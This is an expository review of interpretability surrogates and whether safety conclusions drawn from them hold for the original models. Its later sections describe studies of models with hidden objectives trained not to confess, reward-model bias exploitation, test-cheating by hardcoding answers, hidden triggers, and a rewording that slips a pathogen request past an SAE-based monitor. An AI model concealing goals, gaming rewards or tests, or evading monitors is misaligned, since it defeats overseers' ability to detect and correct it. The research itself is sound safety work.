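Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sentences made only of brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. After "( [ ] { }", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")". Each layer has one attention head. The first head appears to help compute each position's nesting depth. The second finds the most recent unmatched opening bracket, whose type determines the correct closing bracket.

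They simplified the second head in three ways:

- Low-rank projection keeps only the few directions that account for most of the variation in the head's queries and keys.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- One-hot attention gives all the attention to the token with the highest score.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training sentences. One-hot attention needs no data.

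One test set used patterns of opening and closing brackets from the training data, but with different bracket types. Others used new patterns, or sentences nested up to 20 levels deep. The models had to supply closing brackets at least 10 positions after the opening brackets they matched. The original models were perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

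With only four of the 32 dimensions, the low-rank version made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Simplifying the model by clustering caused the same problem. The familiar sentences were also shorter, with at most 30 tokens, but the simplified models made new mistakes even on unfamiliar sentences of similar length.

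The simplified queries and keys seem to preserve whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but blur finer differences in depth. A head that confuses depth 3 with depth 5 makes no mistakes on a sentence that never goes deeper than 4. On deeply nested sentences, even an eight-dimensional simplified version failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. Someone who studied only the simplified version would underestimate how well the original generalizes.

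One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the original well on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. At these depths, the original often gives the right bracket the most attention but also gives too much to others. Suppose the right bracket gets 40% and two brackets of another type get 30% each. The wrong type then has 60%, so the original may choose it, whereas one-hot attention would ignore it. Someone who studied the one-hot version would therefore overestimate the original, and would have had little warning because the two had matched well on new patterns.

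### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time with low-rank projection. Among characters that the original models predicted correctly, the simplified models agreed with them more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

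It was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords. One head, apparently an induction head, mattered much more than the others for repeated names. When the simplified model kept only 16 of this head's 64 dimensions, it agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

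Simplified models showed no visible gap from the originals on Java functions with deeper nesting than the training data. There was also no visible gap in a separate task, where models turned instructions into commands and had to use "jump" in new combinations after seeing it only on its own. Models that generalize well on this task tend to represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs also work for "jump". When the same kind of task required longer sequences than in training, there was a small but consistent gap.

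### Why a good fit can fail elsewhere

Low-rank projection and clustering keep whatever varies most in the data used to fit them. If a direction separates depths 11 and 12 but hardly varies in sentences that stop at depth 10, the fit is likely to drop it. Fitting on a wider range of inputs could fix this, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a model may represent a feature weakly even when the data include it. Rare features and features that are hard to compute often account for little of the variation, so a low-rank fit may drop them even if the model's output depends on them in unusual cases.

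The effect of simplification also depends on the task. In the bracket languages, only the matching bracket determines which type must come next, so attending to the wrong token usually gives the wrong answer. Code written by people has other cues. For instance, a brace that closes a function often stands alone on its line, so a model can predict it without finding the matching brace. This may be why deeper nesting caused no gap in Java. Simplification did more damage to precise copying, which has fewer such cues.

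Fitting to data can't be the only cause of the mismatch, because one-hot attention was not fitted to any data and still diverged from the original model on more deeply nested inputs. It removed an imperfection in the original that had made no difference at shallower depths.

### Sparse autoencoders on new subjects

These experiments used tiny models and simplified one head at a time. Later work found similar gaps in SAEs for models with billions of parameters. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and compared it with a public one for Llama 3.1 8B. They then added a small second SAE for each new subject, trained to predict the original SAE's errors. The table shows the percentage of variance explained.

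| Text | Qwen SAE | With added features | Llama SAE | With added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 71.9 | 71.7–71.9 | 67.2 | 67.1–67.6 |
| UN debates | 69.3 | 77.4 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Chemistry | 57.1 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| Russian | 45.5 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 71.3 |

Both SAEs performed well on UN debates but much worse on chemistry. Only the Qwen SAE failed badly on Russian, so how well a surrogate works on text unlike its training text depends on the surrogate as well as the subject. The missing features mattered to the model's predictions. With the Qwen SAE inserted, the loss on Russian text was 4.72 nats. Adding the missing features reduced it to 2.06, with only about five more features active per token.

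After further training on UN debates, the original SAE explained even more of the variance there (85.0%), but its score on general text fell to 51.5%. Keeping the old features and adding new ones avoided this loss.

SAEs can also fail when every concept is familiar but the combination is new. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes training data in which concept 1 occurs with concept 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. SAEs failed to recover the underlying concepts. Sparse coding, which searches for the best small set of features for each input instead of relying on a trained encoder, did recover them. Engels and colleagues found that a similar search barely helped on a language model's activations, so the encoder may be a bigger problem on new combinations than on ordinary text.

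Other studies tested whether SAE features help classifiers generalize. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers built on SAE features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test prompts changed, for example to another language or from historical figures to cartoon characters. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that, for images, SAE features generalized better than the model's original activations, and that TopK SAEs reconstructed unfamiliar images well. But a feature can help a classifier without playing the same role in the original model, so the classifier results are weak evidence about fidelity.

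### Realigning a surrogate

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tried to measure the mismatch geometrically. They took the 64 directions that dominate the surrogate's decoder and the 64 that dominate the model's activations on new text. With Π_dec and Π_new for the projections onto these two sets of directions, their "faithfulness gap" is

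Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖

The gap is 0 if both sets span the same space, and about 11.3 if they are entirely at right angles. For a transcoder on one layer of GPT-2 Small, it was 5.9 on text like the training data and 6.2 on more recent web pages. It rose to 9.8 on financial filings and 10.0 on prompts designed to make models hallucinate. An SAE for the same model already had a gap of 9.8 on familiar text, so its gap had little room to rise on unfamiliar text, even if the SAE got worse.

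A larger gap didn't always mean worse predictions. Inserting the transcoder changed GPT-2's loss by 0.028 nats on recent web pages but only 0.020 on financial filings, where the gap was much larger. On the hallucination prompts, it changed the loss by 0.047 nats. One reason may be that the transcoder's 24,576 features can cover many more than 64 directions.

Lim and colleagues then rotated the decoder toward the new activations and refitted it, but left the encoder unchanged. This took about 2,000 activations and less than three seconds. On the hallucination prompts, the change in GPT-2's loss fell from 0.047 to 0.001 nats. With an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, the change in loss fell only from 0.065 to 0.060 nats.

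Rotation without refitting closed the gap completely but made the explanation worse. Lim and colleagues removed the 32 most important features and measured how much the score of the model's answer fell. The normalized drop was 0.74 before the rotation and 0.44 after it, so the features identified as important now accounted for less of the answer. Matching the main directions of the activations is therefore not enough to make a surrogate faithful.

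Refitting can also change what a feature does. On one prompt where GPT-2 should answer "American", three features had the same activations before and after refitting, but they switched from favouring unrelated words over nationalities to favouring nationalities. Refitting might therefore change a label based on a feature's effects, but it would not change one based on the text that activates the feature.

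Both repairs need samples of the new text, so they can help someone who knows that a model will read chemistry papers or financial filings, but not someone worried about inputs that nobody has thought to collect.

### Whether faithfulness is more than prediction

Researchers disagree about why it matters if a surrogate's mechanism differs from the model's. Some care only because it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Others think a surrogate can predict every output correctly and still be unfaithful.

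Suppose a network computes 23 × 14 by adding fourteen 23s, while its surrogate uses long multiplication and adds 92 to 230. Both get 322, and the two procedures agree for every pair of positive whole numbers, so comparing their outputs on new pairs could not reveal that they work differently.

Someone who cares only about predictions has no reason to correct this surrogate, since the network's answers will never surprise its users. This view also gives researchers a test they can carry out, because they can try a surrogate on new inputs but usually don't know a large network's true mechanism well enough to compare the surrogate with it. Under this view, the lookup table that matched a Boolean network on all 16 inputs would count as unfaithful only if it went wrong on other inputs, such as numbers between −1 and 1.

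The opposing argument is that people also want to know what would happen if they changed the network. The surrogate does long multiplication, which uses the fact that 3 × 4 = 12, so it implies that deleting this fact would make the answer wrong. But the network only adds, so deleting the fact would not change its answer.

Someone who cares about prediction could reply that predicting the effects of edits is also prediction. In the terms of *Dead Salmons*, the two sides would then be choosing different distributions of queries, one covering only inputs and the other including interventions. I think this difference is more than verbal, because it determines which tests a surrogate must pass. Someone who edits the network's internals needs a surrogate tested on interventions, while someone who only uses the network's answers may not.

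Even for someone who cares only about a model's outputs, knowing its mechanism can help with untested inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used known mechanisms to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In a task that requires choosing between two names, the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second. The researchers copied the activations that carry this information from a new prompt into prompts the model was known to answer correctly. If the outputs changed as the mechanism implied, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

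They scored these predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they changed the language of the names, their method scored 0.997 and the model's own confidence scored 0.767. The score of a probe on the prompt's last token fell from 0.822 on familiar prompts to 0.607. Across five tasks, the method did best on eight of ten tests with altered prompts. Its lead was usually smaller on tasks whose mechanism researchers only partly understood, and on one of these the model's confidence did better.

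But researchers can also predict behaviour from a pattern that doesn't cause it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of a single bracket type. A model could succeed on the training data either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by checking that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which Li and colleagues kept for testing.

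On familiar strings, some models had attention heads that tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Yet when Li and colleagues made attention uniform, models with the most common type of these heads followed the rule more often, so the heads had been hindering the behavior they predicted.

The same experiment suggests that a part that looks dispensable in ablation tests on familiar inputs may be important on others. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Some one-layer models classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, where it often fails, so a surrogate fitted to those strings would be unlikely to include it.

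Li and colleagues could find a predictive pattern because they had hundreds of models trained on the same task and could check how each one generalized. Nobody has hundreds of comparable copies of a frontier model. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) treat successful prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding how models train, since someone can fit a curve to past training runs and predict the next one without knowing what drives the result. Such a curve gives no reason to expect the trend to continue when the conditions change.

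## What must hold for a safety conclusion to carry over

Suppose researchers study a legible model, find nothing dangerous in it, and want to conclude that an unconstrained model is safe. They could argue for this in four ways, and each needs something different:

- Deploy the legible model instead of the original. The conclusion then only has to hold for the legible model, but that model must be good enough to use.
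- Prove that the two models differ by no more than a certain amount on every relevant input. The legible model must also be safe by a wider margin than that.
- Use the legible model to form a hypothesis about the original, then test the hypothesis on the original. This needs a test that the hypothesis would fail if it were false.
- Argue that the original is probably safe because the legible model resembles it. This needs a reason to think that the resemblance extends to whatever would make the original dangerous.

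### Deploying the legible model

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this for simple control tasks in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They trained neural networks to play games and balance poles, then fitted decision trees to imitate the networks. Their method, VIPER, lets the tree play, labels each situation the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken, and fits a new tree to all the examples so far. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes can lead to situations that the network never encounters. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. For the Atari game Pong, it produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while an older method needed 7,967 nodes.

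Bastani and colleagues also built a simpler version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off the walls and the player loses if the paddle at the bottom misses it. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in test games. To prove that it never loses, however long the game lasts, they only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The tree and the ball both follow piecewise linear rules, so a solver can search all the starting positions for an exception.

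The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this flaw by adding a node to the tree or, alternatively, by making the paddle one unit longer. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired system never loses. Vidal and Ferry quote the saying that "understandable models have understandable flaws", and this flaw was easy to repair once the solver had found it.

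The original network did not miss the ball in this case, so the tree had a flaw that the network lacked. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network would miss in other cases, and their proof covers only the repaired tree. The proof also assumes that the ball follows the rules of the toy game. In another task, they proved that a pole balanced on a cart would stay up, but only for ten steps and with a linear approximation of the physics.

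The tree can also perform worse than the network. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189. A computer can still check a tree of that size, but a person would struggle to read it. The compute needs of weight-sparse transformers suggest that, with present methods, the loss would be much larger for frontier language models.

### Bounding the difference

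If developers want to keep the original, they can try to prove that the surrogate never differs from it by much. Let f(x) be the original's danger score on input x, let g(x) be the surrogate's, and suppose that a score of 0.5 or more counts as dangerous. If g(x) never exceeds 0.3 on some domain, and the two scores never differ by more than 0.1 there, then

f(x) ≤ g(x) + 0.1 ≤ 0.4 < 0.5

The original is therefore safe on that domain, even if it works completely differently from the surrogate. Any bound below 0.2 on the difference would be enough.

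Usually, though, researchers know only the average difference. Suppose it is 0.001. The original can reach 0.5 only where the scores differ by at least 0.2. If a share p of inputs had differences that large, those inputs alone would add at least 0.2p to the average, so

0.2p ≤ 0.001, and therefore p ≤ 0.005

The average is consistent with up to 0.5% of inputs crossing the threshold, or 50,000 in 10 million, though the real number may be far lower.

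Researchers can also sample n inputs at random and count how often the models disagree. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This is about 5% when pn = 3, so if they see no disagreements, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. With 10,000 samples, that limit is 0.03%. Lowering it to one in 10 million would take 30 million samples. Even then, the limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution, and someone searching for a way around a model's safeguards does not choose inputs at random.

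The surrogate doesn't improve this bound. Researchers who can run the original model on n random inputs can check directly whether it crosses the threshold, and if it never does, they get the same 3/n bound. A surrogate helps only if it lets them reach conclusions about inputs they haven't tried.

### What verifiers can prove

Verification software can calculate limits on a neural network's output over a whole region of inputs, including inputs nobody has tested. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied such software to circuits in image models. They joined a circuit and the full network into one network that feeds both the same image, then used the software to bound the difference between their outputs. Circuits that researchers had checked only on sample images could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to an image. The verified circuits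 come with a proof that their outputs stay within a stated tolerance of the full network's, but only for images close to the chosen ones.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to SAEs and transcoders for language models. They recorded a layer's activations on a sentence and its paraphrases, drew a region around them, and computed an upper bound on the surrogate's error anywhere in that region. They also searched the region for points with large errors, which gave a lower bound on the largest error. For GPT-2, both bounds tended to rise in later layers, so the verifier's overestimation of the error can't be the only reason the upper bounds are large.

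In their example of the danger, a small rewording of a request about culturing a pathogen changed the surrogate's strongest features to ones describing workplace culture, so a monitor based on those features would have let the request through. Training an SAE against the worst cases in each region lowered the verified error by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. This may be partly because GPT-2 is itself unstable. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

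These bounds apply to one layer at a time, but the argument about danger scores requires a bound on the final output. Ladner and Althoff propose linking the layers by showing that every output from one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. In one GPT-2 layer, the region they could verify was about five times too small for this.

Verified regions can also be too small to contain any other text. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two GPT-2 attention heads that earlier researchers had given the same role, attending to the previous copy of a repeated name. They proved that one head would keep the same main target on all 60 prompts if each number in the input embeddings changed by up to 0.0005, but they could prove this for the other on only one prompt. (The second head had the expected target on only 36 prompts before any change.)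 The result distinguishes two heads that looked alike. But even changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the result doesn't cover any change a user could make by typing.

Better solvers will probably extend these limits. Vidal and Ferry report that one widely used type of optimization solver has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

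### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Understanding how a network works can make it easier to prove something about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can try all of the about 17 million possible inputs, but this becomes impossible for larger models.

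These transformers have one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to prove that they only had to check simple sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all the simple sequences related to an input, it must also be right on that input. Other proofs relied on more of the explanation and needed even less calculation.

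| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proved accuracy falls because a proof has to hold no matter what the unexplained parts do. Ordinary ablation sets those parts to zero or to their average, but a proof must assume they take the values that reduce accuracy most.

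Taking the worst case for each part separately can be far too pessimistic when two parts depend on the same quantity. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 1. Together they always contribute 0, but the proof uses y = 0 for the first and y = 1 for the second, and gets −1. The regrouping in the table moves what the parts share into one place before the proof takes the worst case, which doubled the proven accuracy.

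Unexplained noise causes a similar problem. If a model has 100 small errors of 0.01 with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, because most cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the combined worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation. Models that fitted the explanation more closely got tighter bounds from proofs of the same length.

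In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the reasoning from the danger-score example to networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. For each network, they built an idealized version that follows the explanation exactly and measured how far its score for the right answer exceeds its next-highest score. If this margin is larger than the greatest possible difference between the idealized scores and the real ones, the real network must also be right.

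This method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. For most of the others, it proved nothing. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 didn't fit the explanation, so the proofs had often failed because of a real gap between the explanation and the network. But a proof can also fail because it is unnecessarily pessimistic.

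Researchers wrote these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct several layers. If Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input, and tₗ is the new error at that layer, the total error εₗ satisfies

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

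If each layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the difference after 12 layers is about 41. Crosscoders' errors are currently too large for the bound to be useful for a full model, but it can be useful for a single MLP layer.

The paper also adds a training penalty that makes one feature dominate each neuron's input, to reduce the error from features that interact at the same neuron. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's fidelity with the penalty and 10% without it. The penalty makes the computation easier to bound, but a strong penalty also makes the reconstruction worse.

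### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, prove a weaker kind of statement about much larger models. They bound a language model's average loss using measurements of the same model with an SAE inserted. They first run the SAE on calibration text and list every feature that appears among the 64 strongest for some input. Then they test the model on separate text with the SAE limited to those features. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small failure rate chosen in advance,

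original's loss ≤ L + G + Δm + sampling terms

L is the measured loss with the limited SAE. G is the average difference in loss between the original model and the model with the full SAE. m is the share of test passages that need a feature missing from the list, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The sampling terms account for the chance that the test text was unusually easy, and they shrink in proportion to 1/√N for N test passages.

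The proof assumes that the test passages are sampled independently from the text the conclusion applies to, and that the model, the SAE and the list of features were fixed beforehand. The loss must also have an upper limit, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ensure by averaging every prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

A bound counts as informative here if it is below the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. All three models tested had informative bounds. Losses in the table are in bits per token, and the direct bound comes from testing the original model without an SAE.

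| Model | Test passages | Measured loss | Direct bound | Bound through SAE | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

Uniform guessing is a very weak baseline. A loss of 8.24 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 300 equally likely tokens, and the measured loss of 5.30 bits to choosing among about 40. The bound is loose partly because it adds G to L to cover the possibility that the original model might do worse than the version with the SAE. In practice, inserting an SAE usually raises the loss.

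The direct bound is tighter, so certifying a model's loss doesn't require an SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use the indirect bound to test whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's behaviour to support conclusions about that model. In Llama-3-8B, the answer depended on the layer. At layer 30, L, G and Δm together came to 7.17 bits. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, they came to between 17.05 and 26.29 bits, so no amount of test text could bring the bound below the loss from uniform guessing. The setup may partly explain this, because they kept the 64 strongest features regardless of the rule the SAE was trained with. GPT-2 Small showed much smaller differences between layers.

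The certificate covers average loss on ordinary text, not what the features mean or how the model behaves in rare cases. Replacing the loss with a yes-or-no measure of harm wouldn't help much. With 10,000 test passages, the sampling terms alone would be about 4.4%, so even if the model did no harm in testing, the certificate would allow for harm in up to 440,000 of 10 million cases, compared with 3,000 under the simple 3/n rule.

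### Testing for existence and for absence

Even without a useful bound, researchers can use a legible model to decide what to look for in the original. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict mistakes, then observed those mistakes in the dense models themselves, so the finding doesn't depend on how similar the sparse and dense models are.

This approach works well for showing that a mechanism exists. Suppose a surrogate leads researchers to suspect that a certain direction in the original's activations makes the original write insecure code for one company. They can remove that direction when the prompt mentions the company, and add it when the prompt doesn't. If the security flaws disappear and appear as predicted, and changes of the same size in other directions have no such effect, the original has a mechanism of this kind. This conclusion holds even if the surrogate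 is poor in every other respect.

But the intervention has to be specific. Wu and colleagues re-examined an earlier explanation of their networks that had seemed to pass several intervention tests. They ran the same tests on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. Passing the tests was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have refuted it. A successful intervention may show that a direction affects the output without showing that the whole proposed mechanism is right.

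It is much harder to show that no dangerous mechanism exists. Write the original's danger score as

f(x) = g(x) + e(x)

where g is the surrogate's score and e is the error. Researchers could read every feature in g, find them all harmless, and still know nothing about e. Suppose the original has a hidden trigger that appears in one input in a million and raises its danger score to 0.9, while the surrogate's score stays at 0. This adds only 0.0000009 to the average error. A surrogate with an average error of 0.001 has room for more than a thousand such triggers.

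To claim that nothing dangerous exists, researchers must therefore account for the error term as well as the features. They could prove that the error is too small to push the score over the threshold on any relevant input, as in the example with a maximum error of 0.1. Or they could work out what the error contains. Attribution graphs don't show what it contains, because their error nodes have no incoming edges to trace.

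A small error in reconstructing activations isn't enough either. Ladner and Althoff point out that a surrogate can match the original closely and still have too few features to represent an unsafe concept. A feature can also have a misleading label, and features that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, so researchers need to check what the features do.

Removing a dangerous mechanism doesn't show that the danger is absent either, because the model may have another mechanism that can produce the same behavior on its own. *Dead Salmons* calls this overdetermination. If researchers disable one route to insecure code and the code becomes safe on their test prompts, a second route may still produce insecure code on other prompts.

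### Resemblance alone

Often the only argument for applying a safety conclusion about a legible model to the original is that the two perform alike and make similar mistakes. The Pong example shows why this argument is weak. The tree and the network both scored perfectly in testing, but the tree could lose from a starting position where the network did not. Someone who studied only the tree would have wrongly concluded that the network had the same flaw. The opposite mistake, overlooking a flaw that only the original has, would be more dangerous.

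*Dead Salmons* warns about measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. Agreement on ordinary text measures average behaviour, while a claim that a model won't deceive its users is about behaviour that may be rare and may depend on the situation. Testing agreement on more ordinary text reduces the uncertainty about average behaviour, but it still measures only average behaviour.

Some kinds of resemblance, such as successful bridges between a sparse model and a dense one, are better evidence than similar answers. If researchers had repeatedly used surrogates to find dangerous behaviours that others had planted in the originals, and had rarely missed any, that would also be some reason to trust surrogates on a model whose dangers nobody knows.

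## How surrogates have performed in safety tests

Researchers have tried surrogates on several safety questions, with mixed results. One clear failure comes from Anthropic's attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked a Claude model for an office macro that finds and steals passwords, with many of the words scrambled and erratically capitalized. The model refused. Features connected with refusal were active just before its reply, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

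Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the prompt is so unlike ordinary text. But safety researchers most need explanations for unusual inputs. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in familiar wording, so people trying to get past that training look for wording it didn't cover. Surrogates tend to fit such inputs badly, because they are fitted to minimize average error on mostly ordinary text.

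### Probes for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a classifier built on SAE features could detect harmful user intent in unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. They expected it to have an advantage over an ordinary linear probe. The probe reads the whole activation vector, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features has less opportunity to do so.

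The researchers recorded activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 training prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, which contains dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions. The researchers added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made harmless prompts that looked dangerous, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contains. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making dangerous text harmless.

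The linear probe's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

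Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The table shows how much worse these probes did.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was 16 to 27 times larger on the new datasets and jailbreaks than on new prompts of the same kind. Someone who tested the SAE only on familiar kinds of prompts would have concluded that it kept nearly everything relevant to harmful intent.

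The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues clean their data. In an early version of the test, a feature for question marks was among the best at telling the two sets of prompts apart, because only Alpaca contained questions. The researchers removed such clues before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates how useful the SAEs were. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simple methods without SAEs could also detect such clues, and that adding SAE-based probes to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve results. In a related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

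Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the DeepMind result shows about SAEs. Marks expects that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not produce classifiers that generalize much better. Smith and colleagues accept that "harmful intent", as their datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. This could explain why classifiers with few features did badly, but not the losses in the table, because those probes could use the whole reconstruction.

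### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A probe for harmful intent starts from a known concept, but auditors often don't know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked teams of auditors to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

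SAE-based methods initially seemed the best available for this kind of task. But Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning without looking inside the model, had worked well as a baseline in the exercise. Marks concluded that training data were easier to understand without interpretability than the researchers had realized. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that auditors need SAEs, even if SAEs can help them.

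Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a model with a hidden goal of this kind, which they already knew. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The model in the study had learned to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. To the researchers' surprise, transcoder features for these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, whatever the subject.

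Attribution graphs suggested that these features also caused the model to end some responses strangely. After listing law schools for a user, the model advised them in 42% of samples to call 911 about crimes and in 56% to vote. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features in the model itself, these figures fell to 6% and 0%. This is good evidence that the features contribute to the behaviour.

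In another case, the graph was less reliable about how much the features mattered. The model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, and the graph attributed this mostly to a direct link between recipes and chocolate, and only weakly to the bias features. But steering against those features changed the answer to "vegetables".

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They warn that if their methods found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that it is safe. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and their method would detect such a goal one time in three. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to about 7%. With a method that detects 95% of such goals, it would fall to about 0.6%.

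### Fifty-six planted behaviours

Human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained it not to confess. They produced 56 models by varying both kinds of training. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

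With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many texts for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAE features did help in one case. On a model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, which prompted it to ask about AI policy. Three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15.

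Sometimes the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The SAE had features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this cheating. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that hidden behaviours produced by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

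### When the model changes after the surrogate is fitted

Part of the problem in AuditBench may be that the SAEs were out of date. The company Goodfire had released them for the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues applied them to fine-tuned versions. Other auditors will often have the same problem, because developers change their models frequently and fitting a new surrogate each time takes a lot of compute.

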